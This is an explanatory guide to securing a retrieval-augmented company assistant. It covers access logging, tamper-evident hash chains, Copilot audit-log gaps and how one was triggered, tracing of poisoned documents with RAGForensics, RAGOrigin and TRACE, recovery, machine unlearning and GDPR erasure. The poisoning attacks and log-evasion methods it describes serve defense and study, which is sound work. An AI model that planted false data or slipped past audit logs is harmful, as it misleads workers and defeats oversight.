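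Next, the filter can run on live questions for a few weeks without removing anything, while an engineer reviews what it would have removed. The company may decide that the filter should never silently remove passages containing pressure limits or other safety figures. Instead, the assistant can show both figures with their sources and tell the technician to ask an engineer before opening the pump. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the embedding model, the chunk size or the number of passages retrieved, because any of these changes can shift the scores relative to the threshold.

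## Keeping access logs and tracing a bad answer to its source

Some poisoned documents will get past the filters, and some permission checks will fail. Suppose a technician reports that the assistant gave 16 bar as the limit for line 3. The company then needs to know which chunks were in the prompt, who added them and who else got the same answer. It can find out only if its software recorded those facts at the time.

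### What to record

| Event | What the entry should contain |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | User and groups, question, identifier and version of each chunk, permission decision, answer identifier |
| Answer from a cache | The same, with the chunks behind the stored answer |
| Write | The file's provenance record, and the identifiers of the chunks made from it |
| Deletion | Who asked, who approved, the identifiers removed and the copies reached, but not the deleted text |
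| Administrative act | Account, old setting and new setting, including changes to permissions, restored backups and changes to the logging itself |
| Reading the log | Who searched it, and for what |

An entry for the technician's question might look like this, with only two of the ten chunks shown:

```json
{
  "entry": 4182207,
  "time": "2026-12-04T14:02:11Z",
  "event": "retrieval",
  "user": "technician-118",
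  "groups": ["maintenance"],
  "query": "pressure limit for the pump on line 3",
  "policy_version": 31,
  "chunks": [
    {"id": "ds-7741-02", "version": "9f3c...", "decision": "permit"},
    {"id": "man-0312-18", "version": "41ab...", "decision": "permit"}
  ],
  "model": "assistant-2026-11",
  "answer": "ans-990127",
  "previous_hash": "c07d..."
}
```

The version is a hash of the chunk's text. Without it, if a supplier replaced the false data sheet with a correct one after it had caused harm, the identifier would lead the investigator to the harmless document. The company also has to keep the old text for as long as it may need to investigate, since nobody can turn a hash back into text.

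Logs take up so little storage that there is little reason to leave fields out. At 2 kilobytes per entry, 5,000 questions a day add about 3.7 gigabytes a year.

Microsoft says each audit record for its Copilot assistant lists the user, the time, where the interaction happened, and references to the files or sites that Copilot accessed. If several AI agents pass work to each other, Darapaneni and colleagues recommend logging every handoff so that an investigator can follow the chain from the source data to the final action.

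The search service should write the log entry itself before it returns any chunks, and return nothing if the write fails. A broken log then also stops the assistant, which some companies will find too strict. Without this rule, though, people could read confidential documents with no record whenever the log is down.

### Copying that leaves no query

The query log doesn't record the theft of a backup, because the thief doesn't query the assistant. The thief can then search the copy, or run an inversion attack on its embeddings, on another machine where the company keeps no log.

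Copying the whole knowledge base through the chat window would leave at least 100,000 log entries, while copying the storage volume might leave only one, in the cloud provider's log, recording that an account made a snapshot. The company therefore needs to log snapshots, backup restores, bulk exports and direct file reads, and should treat any unexpected one as urgent. Qdrant, for example, couldn't rule out that its user directory had been copied, because it hadn't logged reads.

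Encrypting backups also helps with access logging if the key is kept in a separate key service. A thief then has to request the key or get the service to decrypt the data, and the service can log either request. A thief who already has the key doesn't need to contact the service, so its log won't record the theft.

### The log is sensitive too

Anyone who reads the access log can learn part of an accident report from a question like "Was she wearing gloves when the pump opened?" They can also learn things that appear in no document, such as which employees have been looking up the grievance procedure. Even a list of chunk identifiers shows who has been reading about what.

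Administrators often have more access to logged prompts and responses than users realize. Office 365 for IT Pros' *The Open Nature of Microsoft 365 Copilot Diagnostic Logs* points out that the diagnostic logs administrators can send to Microsoft on a user's behalf are in plain text, so administrators can read them.

The company could reasonably split the log, keeping identifiers, times and permission decisions for a year and the wording of questions in a separate encrypted store for 60 days. Investigators would need a second person's approval to read the questions. The people who run the vector database should be able to add entries to the log but not change or delete them, because otherwise an intruder with their credentials could remove the evidence.

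Every part of the log needs a deletion date, based on how long a problem can go unnoticed. If a false pressure limit sits in the knowledge base for five months before anyone checks it, a 60-day log can't be used to identify most of the people who received it. Identifiers kept for a year could be used to find them, even if the questions were deleted sooner.

### Hash chains

An intruder or a dishonest administrator may try to alter the log. A hash chain makes this detectable by including the hash of each entry's predecessor in the next calculation:

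hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Suppose a toy "hash" starts at 0 and, for each entry, multiplies the previous value by 7, adds the entry and keeps the last two digits.

| Entry | Original value | Original hash | After tampering | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 30 | 14 | 31 | 15 |
| 3 | 45 | 43 | 45 | 50 |

Changing the second entry also changes the third hash, even though the third entry is unchanged. A real system would use a function such as SHA-256, which produces a 32-byte hash and is designed so that nobody can find a different entry with the same hash.

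An administrator who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every hash after it. To prevent this from going unnoticed, the company has to send the latest hash regularly to someone that administrator can't influence, such as an outside auditor. If it sends the hash every hour, an administrator can rewrite at most the last hour of entries without being detected.

### Merkle trees

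To confirm that an old entry belongs to a chained log, an auditor who holds the latest hash has to recalculate every hash from that entry onwards. For the oldest of 1,048,576 entries, this takes data from all 1,048,575 later ones, which would be 33.6 megabytes even if the chain used a 32-byte hash in place of each full entry.

A Merkle tree needs far less. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one hash is left. For four entries with hashes h₁ to h₄, this last hash, called the root, is

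root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

To show that entry 3 is in the log, the company gives the auditor the entry, its position and two hashes, h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). The auditor hashes entry 3, combines the result with h₄, combines that with H(h₁, h₂) and compares the outcome with the root. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

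The auditor sees only one entry in full, which helps protect privacy. Someone could still guess a short entry by hashing guesses and comparing them with the stored hash, so the software should add a long random number to each entry before hashing it. This also lets the company respect the end date, because it can delete an old entry and its random number but keep the hash so that the rest of the tree can still be checked.

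Both methods protect only the entries the software wrote. If it never logged an event, there is no entry to alter and every hash will still be correct.

### The Copilot audit gap

Normally, when somebody asks Microsoft 365 Copilot to summarize a file, the audit log shows that Copilot accessed the file for that person. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed that some of these records were missing. He found that he could cause the fault by asking Copilot to summarize a file and leave out the link to it. He wrote in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that this worked on any file, including ones he hadn't opened through Copilot before.

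Sources differ on what was missing. Korman describes the log as empty, while heise online's *AI assistant* describes an entry with nothing in it. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) says the event was recorded without details of the SharePoint files. In each version, an investigator looking for everyone who had read a particular file would have missed some of them.

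Korman came across the fault while testing a product that relied on the log, so other users had probably triggered it by accident too. According to heise online, Michael Bargury of Zenity had already described the problem at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024.

Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft straight away. By 10 July Copilot's behavior had changed, and Microsoft scheduled the full fix for 17 August. Microsoft declined to give the flaw a CVE number, the usual public identifier for a vulnerability. It told Korman that it assigns them "when customers need to take action to stay protected", and that this fix would reach customers automatically. When he objected that this contradicted Microsoft's published policy, the company replied that it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical", which put it below the threshold for a CVE number. On 14 August, Microsoft told him that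 it had no plans to inform customers.

The reasoning about updates is fair, since customers had nothing to install. But the fix couldn't restore the missing records, and a hospital or a company in a lawsuit might well have needed to know that its old logs were unreliable.

The trigger suggests that the log entry depended on the link in the answer, although Microsoft hasn't confirmed this. That possibility is a good reason to have the search service write the log, because the wording of a question can't influence that service, just as it can't influence a permission filter.

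Even when the log works properly, a search for the usual "FileAccessed" events will miss these reads, because the log records Copilot's access as a "CopilotInteraction" instead.

### Missing records of administrative acts

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, found a similar gap in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) lists four acts that left no entry in late August 2025, although Microsoft's documentation said they would:

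- changing an agent's authentication
- changing the settings of its conversation log
- sharing it with other users
- publishing a new version

Someone with editing rights could have removed the login requirement from an agent, switched off its conversation log, published the changes and then extracted the agent's data as an anonymous visitor. The company would have had no record of any of these steps.

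Microsoft fixed all four by October. In November, Datadog found that two of them, for authentication and conversation logging, had stopped working reliably. They were still unreliable when Datadog published its report in March 2026, and Microsoft's engineers had been unable to reproduce the problem. Microsoft's *MC1169075* (2025) announced that administrators' actions on Copilot agents would start to appear in the audit log between late October and mid-November 2025, so the log probably doesn't include earlier ones.

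A company can look for gaps in its logs by repeating Datadog's method. A tester performs every action that should be logged, waits a day for slow entries, and checks that each one is there. For file reads, the tester should phrase the request in several ways, including one that asks for no links. The tester should repeat the test after updates, since two of Datadog's four fixes didn't last.

Comparing the log with an independent count can reveal missing entries during normal use. If the model provider bills the company for 5,000 prompts and the log has 4,960 answers, either the software retried some prompts or 40 answers have no entry.

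### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems, whether or not they use retrieval, but has no special logging rule for retrieval databases. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the organization using the system to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

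Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. An assistant that looks up pressure limits in manuals usually would not be high-risk, but it probably would be if the pump manufacturer used it to rank job applicants or evaluate staff. An assistant that serves as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, could also be high-risk.

None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the amendment postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A company that might be covered should still design its log now, because it can't add missing fields to old entries.

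### From a wrong answer to a list of suspects

With a complete log, the investigation into line 3 starts with ten chunks out of a million. An engineer can read these half-page chunks in a few minutes, which is probably the best method for a false pressure limit. Automatic tracing becomes useful when there are many reports, or when the cause is hard to see, as with a planted text that makes the assistant refuse to answer.

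One automatic test is to leave out one chunk at a time and ask the question again. This finds a single planted document. But if the supplier planted five, the other four still produce "16 bar" whenever one is left out, so the test flags none of them.

Another option is to adapt RobustRAG, which generates a separate answer from each chunk, and flag any chunk whose answer shares keywords with the wrong one. Two studies by the same research group tested this against PoisonedRAG on the same set of questions. The method wrongly flagged 8% of sound texts in one study and 40% in the other, so its reliability depends heavily on the setup.

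### RAGForensics

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, present a method called RAGForensics, which starts from a user's report of a question and a wrong answer:

1. The software retrieves the top-k texts for the question.
2. For each text, a language model judges whether the text tries to induce the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is correct.
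3. The software sets aside the texts that the model blames and searches again.
4. It stops when it has found k texts that the model considers innocent.

The repeated search matters because planted texts can rank just below the top-k results. If the company removed only the chunks in the original prompt, the next five planted sheets could take their place.

RAGForensics correctly classified 97.4–99.6% of texts as planted or sound across three attacks and three public collections. It wrongly flagged 0.4–2.7% of sound texts and missed at most 3.2% of planted ones. Accuracy stayed above 96% when the attacker added the correct answer to the planted texts, or added a sentence claiming that these texts led to the correct answer.

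### RAGOrigin

The judging model in RAGForensics has to read the planted text, so instructions in that text can mislead it. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) found in *Who Taught the Lie?* that this was a serious weakness and proposed RAGOrigin, which relies on scores instead of a model's verdict.

RAGOrigin first sets how many of the top search results to examine. It splits the ranked texts into groups of k and has the system answer the question from each group in turn. It stops once half the groups tried so far don't produce the wrong answer. If the first five chunks lead to the wrong answer, "16 bar", and the next five lead to "6 bar", it examines those ten. If the second group also leads to "16 bar", it continues to at least the fourth group.

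Each text in these groups then gets three scores: its similarity to the question, how well it helps a small model predict the wording of the question, and how well it helps that model predict the wrong answer. RAGOrigin puts the scores on a common scale, where 0 is the average for the group under examination, and takes their mean. With invented scores for four chunks, the result might be:

| Chunk | Similarity | Predicts the question | Predicts "16 bar" | Mean |
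|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted sheet 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.07 |
| Planted sheet 2 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.87 |
| Manual page | −0.4 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −0.80 |
| Delivery note | −1.4 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −1.13 |

K-means, the clustering method that TrustRAG also uses, divides the means into two groups, and RAGOrigin blames the higher one.

On two of the collections, RAGOrigin classified 97–100% of texts correctly and wrongly flagged at most 3% of sound ones. The table compares the two methods on Natural Questions. In this test, the jamming and Phantom attacks were both meant to make the system refuse to answer.

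| Attack | Planted texts missed, RAGForensics | Attack success after removal, RAGForensics | Same two figures, RAGOrigin |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 0% | 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Jamming | 61% | 68% | 0%, 0% |
| Phantom | 79% | 90% | 0%, 0% |

RAGOrigin also worked against attackers who knew its method, and on false answers that depended on two planted texts together. Tracing one answer took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost at most $0.0004 in commercial model fees, excluding hardware.

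Its clustering step uses K-means with two groups, which will nearly always split the texts in two, even if all of them are sound or all are planted. This may explain why a simplified version that examined only the top five texts missed 48% of PoisonedRAG's texts. Those texts often fill all five places, and a forced split would label about half of them as sound.

### Blaming sound documents

At a 3% rate of false blame, ten investigations that each examine 20 sound chunks will wrongly blame about six chunks in total. One of those might be the only page with the correct limit.

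Both methods look for texts that support the reported answer without checking whether that answer is false. A dishonest supplier could report the correct limit of 6 bar as an error, and the software might trace it to the manual and recommend removing the page that states it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend that a person verify the result. An engineer should therefore confirm that the answer is wrong before tracing starts, and software should not delete a document based on a user's report alone.

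Some wrong answers come from the model rather than from a document. RAGOrigin checks for this by asking the model the same question without documents and seeing whether it gives the same wrong answer. This correctly identified 97% of errors that had occurred without an attack. RAGForensics instead removes the texts it identifies as the cause and asks again. If the error remains, it classifies the error as not caused by an attack. Neither check distinguishes a planted data sheet from an outdated one uploaded in good faith, so the company has to use its provenance records to tell them apart.

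### Token influence attribution

*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TRACE, which looks for an attack before the system answers. It doesn't need a report of a wrong answer, but it does need access to a model's internals, so a company can't run it on a model it only rents.

TRACE measures how strongly each token in a retrieved text affects the probability that the model will begin its reply with "Yes, the answer is:". If x is the token's embedding and y is that phrase, the influence is the size of the gradient:

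influence(x) = ‖∇ₓ log P(y | text)‖

A large value means a small change to the token would change the probability a lot. TRACE takes the most influential words of each text and keeps those that recur across several texts. It then repeats the calculation with each recurring phrase in place of y. If influential words again recur across the texts, it raises an alarm. For line 3, the recurring phrase might be "16 bar".

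With balanced settings, TRACE detected 88% of poisoned sets of search results and raised false alarms on 13% of clean ones. If 5 of the pump manufacturer's 1,000 daily questions retrieved poisoned texts, TRACE would catch four or five of them and raise about 131 false alarms. Because of these false alarms, Chen and colleagues recommend it only as a first screen. TRACE also tends to flag sound texts that agree with each other. In a small test with 17 questions for which at least three sound texts supported the correct answer, it raised false alarms 39% of the time.

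| | RAGForensics | RAGOrigin | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A reported wrong answer | A reported wrong answer | The search results, before an answer |
| Result | A list of blamed texts | A list of blamed texts | An alarm, and often the attacker's answer |
| Accuracy | 97.4–99.6% of texts classified correctly | 97–100% of texts classified correctly | 88% of poisoned sets detected |
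| False blame | 0.4–2.7% of sound texts | Up to 3% of sound texts | 13% of clean sets |
| Time per question | 5–17 seconds | About 2 seconds | 1–9 seconds |
| Main weakness | Planted instructions that mislead the judge | False reports, and a forced split into two groups | A single planted text, and honest agreement |

The times for RAGForensics and TRACE come from a test with the same small models, while RAGOrigin ran on different hardware. On this evidence, which comes mostly from its own developers, RAGOrigin is the best choice of the three for tracing a reported answer. TRACE can then suggest a phrase to search for in the rest of the knowledge base.

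### Recovering from a poisoned document

Once an engineer has confirmed that the limit for line 3 is 6 bar, the company should warn the maintenance staff before doing anything else. It can then proceed as follows:

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Save the prompt, the chunks, the log entries and the latest root hash, so that later changes can't destroy them.
2. **Isolate the document.** Block all its chunks from search without deleting them, and do the same in replicas. Remove cached answers, summaries and stored memories that drew on them. Suspend the supplier's upload rights.
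3. **Find related documents.** Look for other files from the same account, firm or week, for chunks with similar embeddings, and for other texts that give 16 bar for line 3. A false claim in different words may escape the similarity search, and a different false claim may turn up only through the upload records.
4. **Find the affected answers.** Search the log for every answer whose prompt included a blocked chunk.
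5. **Ask those questions again.** Use each original user's permissions, so that the check doesn't expose documents the user couldn't read, and compare the new answers with the old ones.
6. **Correct the record.** Tell the people who received a wrong answer, restore any sound documents that the company blocked by mistake, and fix the upload route before reopening it.

Suppose the log shows that the supplier's chunks appeared in 62 prompts over two weeks. When the company repeats the questions, 48 answers stay the same in substance and 14 change. Nine of the 14 original answers had given the false limit, and someone should immediately phone the users who received them. Because models can phrase an answer differently each time, the company should compare the figures and instructions, and an engineer should read any answer about safety.

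The company should also repeat the original question in several wordings, because another planted sheet may take the place of the blocked one. Backups from those two weeks still contain the false data sheet, so the restore procedure has to apply the list of blocked documents before the assistant starts answering questions again.

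## How deleting from a database differs from unlearning in a model

Blocking a document stops it from influencing answers but doesn't erase it, and the former employee has asked the pump manufacturer to erase her data. The database stores the accident report as a dozen chunks with known identifiers, which the company can delete without changing the text of any other chunk. Suppose the company has also fine-tuned (further trained) its language model on the same archive. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, contain no entry for the accident report that anyone could delete.

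A toy model with a single weight w shows why. Each training example is a number y, and training moves the weight halfway towards it:

new w = w + 0.5 × (y − w)

| Training step | Weight with the report | Weight without the report |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| Accident report (y = 8) | 4 | Skipped |
| Manual page (y = 4) | 4 | 2 |
| Data sheet (y = 6) | 5 | 4 |

The accident report moved the weight by 4, but subtracting 4 from the final weight gives 1 instead of 4, the correct value without the report. The report also changed the effect of later examples, since the manual page moved the weight by 2 in one run and not at all in the other. With three examples, anyone can run the training again. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) explains that for a large network, nobody has a practical way to calculate what one example did to the weights, and that most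 training also shuffles the examples at random.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Let A be the training procedure, D the training data, F the records to forget and U the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if

U(A(D), F) has the same probability distribution as A(D without F)

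The definition compares distributions because two training runs on the same data can produce different weights. For the same reason, inspecting the finished model cannot establish that unlearning was exact. The evidence has to come from the procedure that produced the model.

Differential privacy doesn't meet this definition, because it limits each record's influence on the model without eliminating it. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that a limit of zero would prevent the model from learning anything from its data.

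Retraining from scratch without the records removes their influence exactly, but for a large language model it takes a great deal of computation. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the existing weights to try to get a similar result. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the records to forget, so that the model becomes worse at predicting them. Other methods train the model on random answers or scramble its internal representation of a subject. Researchers usually judge the result by asking the model questions, because they have no retrained model to compare it with.

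Vendors can use the word "unlearning" to mean different things. In *Position*, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) want to reserve it for removing the influence of specified training data, with retraining as the standard of comparison. They would call a model that merely refuses to answer "aligned" or "suppressed". In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) instead call removing specified data "untraining" and use "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or ability. The former employee's request concerns specified data, so a test showing that a model has lost its knowledge of hazardous biology is weak evidence that the request has been met.

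### Sharded training

Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation needed for exact unlearning by dividing the training data into separate parts, or shards, and training an independent model on each. To answer a question, the system runs all the models and combines their predictions, for example by a vote. Each record influences only one model, so removing it requires retraining only that model.

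Suppose the pump manufacturer divides its million chunks into 10 shards of 100,000. To remove one chunk, it retrains only that shard's model, on the remaining 99,999 chunks. Training time is roughly proportional to the amount of data, so this takes about a tenth as long as retraining the whole system.

The company can reduce retraining further by dividing each shard into slices. It trains the model on the first slice, then on the first two together, and so on, saving the weights before adding each new slice. With ten slices and the same number of passes at each stage, the stages take 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 units of computation, or 55 in total. If the chunk is in the last slice, the company repeats only the last stage, which takes 10 units. If it is in the first slice, the company repeats all 55. The average over the ten slices is 38.5 units, or 70% of the shard's training, so a removal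 requires repeating an average of 7% of the whole system's training.

These savings shrink quickly when a request covers several records in different shards. If the company assigns records to shards at random and handles a request as one batch, the expected number of affected shards is 10 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) for n records.

| Records to remove | Shards to retrain, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.1 |
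| 12 | 7.2 |
| 30 | 9.6 |

If the accident report's dozen chunks were scattered across the shards, deleting them would therefore mean retraining about seven of the ten models. Putting everything about one person in the same shard would be much better, although a report that names two people makes this harder.

Smaller shards also make weaker models. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues handled eight deletion requests on a set of shopping records 4.63 times faster than by retraining, and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder image collection, handling 39 requests was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by 19 points. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduced that loss to about two points, but the deletion guarantee then covered only the later training. These models were all classifiers, which choose from a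 list of labels. A company assistant built this way would have to run every shard's language model for each answer.

The guarantee also assumes that people don't choose what to delete by looking at the trained models, but somebody may well ask for erasure after seeing what an assistant says about them. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) shows how to extend the guarantee to such requests by choosing the shards independently of one another.

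### Replaying the training run

Another exact method keeps a single model and repeats part of its training. In *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025), the software records the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rate at every step, and saves the weights at intervals. To remove a record, it returns to the last weights saved before the record was first used and repeats the training from there, replacing the record with a blank that has no effect. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters and a random 5% of the data removed, the result matched a separate run without those records bit for bit.

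This method also requires a lot of retraining when the records to be deleted are scattered through the training data. If each record appears once in training, the first of nine randomly placed records comes on average a tenth of the way through, so the company has to repeat 90% of the run. The method works only if the company recorded the training in this way from the start, which rules it out for most existing models.

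Even exact unlearning can reveal what it removed if someone has both the old model and the new one. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) describes an attack that uses the difference between the two to extract the deleted text. In a test with a small model, the extraction success rate was 7% with the old model alone and 12% with both. So a company that has published its model can't protect the deleted records just by publishing a corrected version.

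### Bringing forgotten knowledge back

Approximate unlearning often looks successful until the model gets a little more training. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) had a 6-billion-parameter model unlearn a set of paper abstracts and code. One method lowered its accuracy on those texts from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the settings. A single training pass over the same texts raised it back to about 77%.

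That result is weaker than it sounds, because showing a model the deleted text also teaches it the text again. The evidence is stronger if training on other material brings the knowledge back. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (November 2026) reports a test in which Qwen3-8B, an open model, unlearned hazardous biology by gradient ascent, and its score on questions about the subject fell from 64.8% to 38.9%. The researchers then fine-tuned it on 100 held-out samples from the same subject. After 25 steps the score was 61.0%, which is 85% of the way back, and after 100 steps it was 64.5%. With the paper's new unlearning method, the score after 100 steps was lower, at 58.4%, but most of the knowledge still returned.

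Studies disagree about how closely new training material must relate to forgotten knowledge to restore it. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which even unrelated text restored the knowledge. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that a few related samples restored it fully but unrelated ones did not. An operator can also restore knowledge by accident. Ataee and Triantafillou cite a 2025 finding that quantization, which rounds a model's weights to save memory, can bring it back.

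Ataee and Triantafillou measured how strongly each weight affects a model's errors on a text, before and after applying 12 unlearning methods. Three of the methods did almost nothing to Llama 3.1 8B, changing this measure by less than 1% for every kind of text. A better-known method, RMU, changed it by 7.1% for the hazardous material, but also by 6.0% for legitimate texts in the same fields. The model's perplexity on those legitimate texts rose about a hundredfold. Making a model unlearn one employee's accident could similarly damage what it knows about accidents in general.

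Fine-tuning attacks need the model's weights or a service that lets customers train it, so a user of the chat window can't carry them out. But some methods teach the model to refuse questions about the forgotten subject, and a refusal can hint at what was forgotten. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) identified every forgotten person or thing and reconstructed up to 95% of the forgotten prompts, using only questions and knowledge of the data the model had kept. If the pump manufacturer's model answered questions about every former employee except one, a colleague could guess who had asked for erasure.

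Lasting, targeted removal may still be possible. Xu and colleagues found one case that seemed irreversible and left the model's other knowledge intact. But they also found such cases exceptionally hard to produce, so a company shouldn't promise such a removal to someone who asks for erasure.

### Keeping facts out of the weights

Because removing a fact from a model's weights is difficult, a developer can try to keep it out in the first place. In *SILO Language Models*, Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023) trained a model only on text they considered low in legal risk, such as old books, court decisions and permissively licensed code. They put riskier text, including copyrighted books and medical notes, in a separate datastore that the model retrieves from when generating text.

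In the more successful version, the datastore records which word followed each passage. When the model is about to write a word, the software finds similar passages and mixes their next words with the model's own prediction:

P(word) = (1 − λ) × P_model(word) + λ × P_datastore(word)

Suppose λ is 0.5, so the model and the datastore have equal weight. The model gives "6" a probability of 0.1 as the pressure limit for line 3, and the datastore gives it 0.9, so the mixture gives 0.5. If the company deletes the passages that contain the limit and the datastore's probability falls to 0, the mixture's probability falls to 0.05 without any training.

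Min and colleagues tested deletion with the Harry Potter novels. They measured how well SILO predicted each novel when the datastore contained the other six, and again when it contained none of them. The average perplexity (lower is better) was 12.9 with the other novels, 16.5 without them and 17.4 with no datastore at all. Deletion therefore removed most of the datastore's benefit, and the rest came from other books.

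SILO's weights contain personal data because Min and colleagues didn't filter it out of the training text, which includes court decisions that are in the public domain but full of names. The datastore also slows the model down, and the model can still copy any text the operator hasn't deleted from it.

Limited memory language models apply the separation to individual facts. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) introduced them in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*. Before training, software finds the facts in the text and writes each one as a lookup, such as

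(pump on line 3, pressure limit) → 6 bar

It stores the lookup in a database and also inserts it into the training text. Training normally penalizes a model for every token that it predicts badly. Here the penalty leaves out the set V of tokens that the database returned:

loss = −(the sum of log p(token) over all tokens not in V)

Training rewards the model for writing the right lookup and using the result well, but not for predicting "6 bar", so the model is less likely to memorize the figure.

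Zhao and colleagues built a database of 54.6 million facts from Wikipedia. A 382-million-parameter model using it got 31.9% of the facts right in short biographies, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model of the same size and training data. After entries were deleted, the model also passed a standard unlearning test, because its answers showed no statistically significant difference from those of a model never trained on the deleted facts, though such a test can miss a small difference. *Co-LMLM* (2026) reports a similar result for a successor model.

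### What a limited memory model still knows after deletion

In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (July 2026), Raeesi and Roed looked at single facts instead of averages. They asked the 382-million-parameter model each question with the fact in the database, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and the search switched off. A correct answer in the last case must come from the weights or a lucky guess.

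With the search off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of 12,228 tests, or about 13 times. It did so more often with the search on, at a rate that depended on what else was in the database.

| Database | Correct before deletion | Still correct after deletion |
|---|---|---|
| The released Wikipedia database | About 46% | 0.7% |
| A small test database of plain facts | About 33% | 3.7% |
| The same facts under other names | About 33% | 6.2% |
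| Plain facts, plus similar ones with different answers | About 46% | 7.2% |
| Plain facts, plus others that lead to the same answer | About 33% | 13.6% |

In the last row, about two fifths of the correct answers survived the deletion. For example, Raeesi and Roed deleted the entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, but the model used another entry that gave it as the seat of the US government. The deletion procedure removed every alternative name for a fact, but not different facts with the same answer.

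The software also returned the closest entry even when none matched well, which probably made such recoveries more common. The test databases had only 100 to 240 facts each, and one small model produced all the answers. The audit is good evidence that this design keeps facts out of the weights, but the 13.6% comes from a deliberately difficult database and isn't an estimate of the rate in a real one.

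### When removing the record is not enough

The pump manufacturer's assistant uses an ordinary language model, which has no such separation. If a local newspaper reported the accident, the developer may have trained the model on the article, and the assistant could name the former employee even after the company emptied its database. The company can adapt Raeesi and Roed's method to find out where an answer comes from.

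| Accident report | Search | What a correct answer about the accident suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Present | On | The question is a usable test |
| Deleted | On | A copy, another document or the model's training still supplies the answer |
| Deleted | Off | The model learned the answer in training, or guessed it |

The tester should start a new conversation for each test, and switch off the cache and the assistant's memory for the last one. A wrong answer is weaker evidence than a correct one, because a differently worded question might still get the correct answer.

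Deleting the report leaves in place any other documents that repeat the facts. The accident may also appear in a committee's minutes, an insurer's letter and a note in the revised manual on why technicians must now release the pressure first. A search for the former employee's name would find some of these but miss a sentence about "the technician injured on line 3", which may still identify her to anyone who worked there.

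The facts may also survive in the system's own summaries and saved memories. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes memory software for AI agents that has to erase a remembered fact separately from every store that holds it, but doesn't reach backups or copies on other machines. If the company fine-tunes its language model or embedding model on documents or logged questions, those records also become training examples, which are harder to remove from a model than from a database.

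Exact unlearning, applied to a search index, would leave the index that the company would have built without the accident report. Deleting the report from an HNSW index doesn't usually achieve this, because the report influenced which links the software made between other chunks. *Ghost Echoes* (2026) reports that deleting a record measurably shifted the set of chunks that a search returned, and by more than deleting another record on the same subject did. Five relevant questions were enough to detect the shift. Some shift is unavoidable, since another chunk takes the deleted one's place in the top-k. The finding shows that an observer may be able to tell that something was deleted, which is much less harmful than recovering its contents.

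### The legal duty to erase

Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in six situations. For example, a company must erase data that it processed unlawfully or no longer needs for the purpose it collected the data for. The right has exceptions, such as data that the company is legally obliged to keep or needs for legal claims.

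The pump manufacturer may therefore have to keep the accident report because of workplace safety rules or a possible compensation claim. This is a reason to keep it in the safety department's files, but a much weaker reason to keep a dozen searchable chunks of it in the assistant's knowledge base, so the company should decide about each use separately.

Chakraborttii and colleagues, who reconstructed text from soft-deleted embeddings, write that European guidelines require erasure to be "verifiable and irreversible" and to reach backups. They cite *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators. Those guidelines are a poor basis for the claim because they deal only with search engines, and mainly with requests to remove links from the results for a person's name. The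 EDPB explains that removing such links doesn't completely erase the data, which stay on the original website and in the search engine's index and cache. Such a removal is closer to soft deletion than to irreversible erasure. The guidelines require full erasure from the index only in exceptional cases.

The GDPR itself is a stronger basis for the duty to have evidence. Articles 5 and 24 require a company to be able to show that it complies, so it needs some record of what it erased and where.

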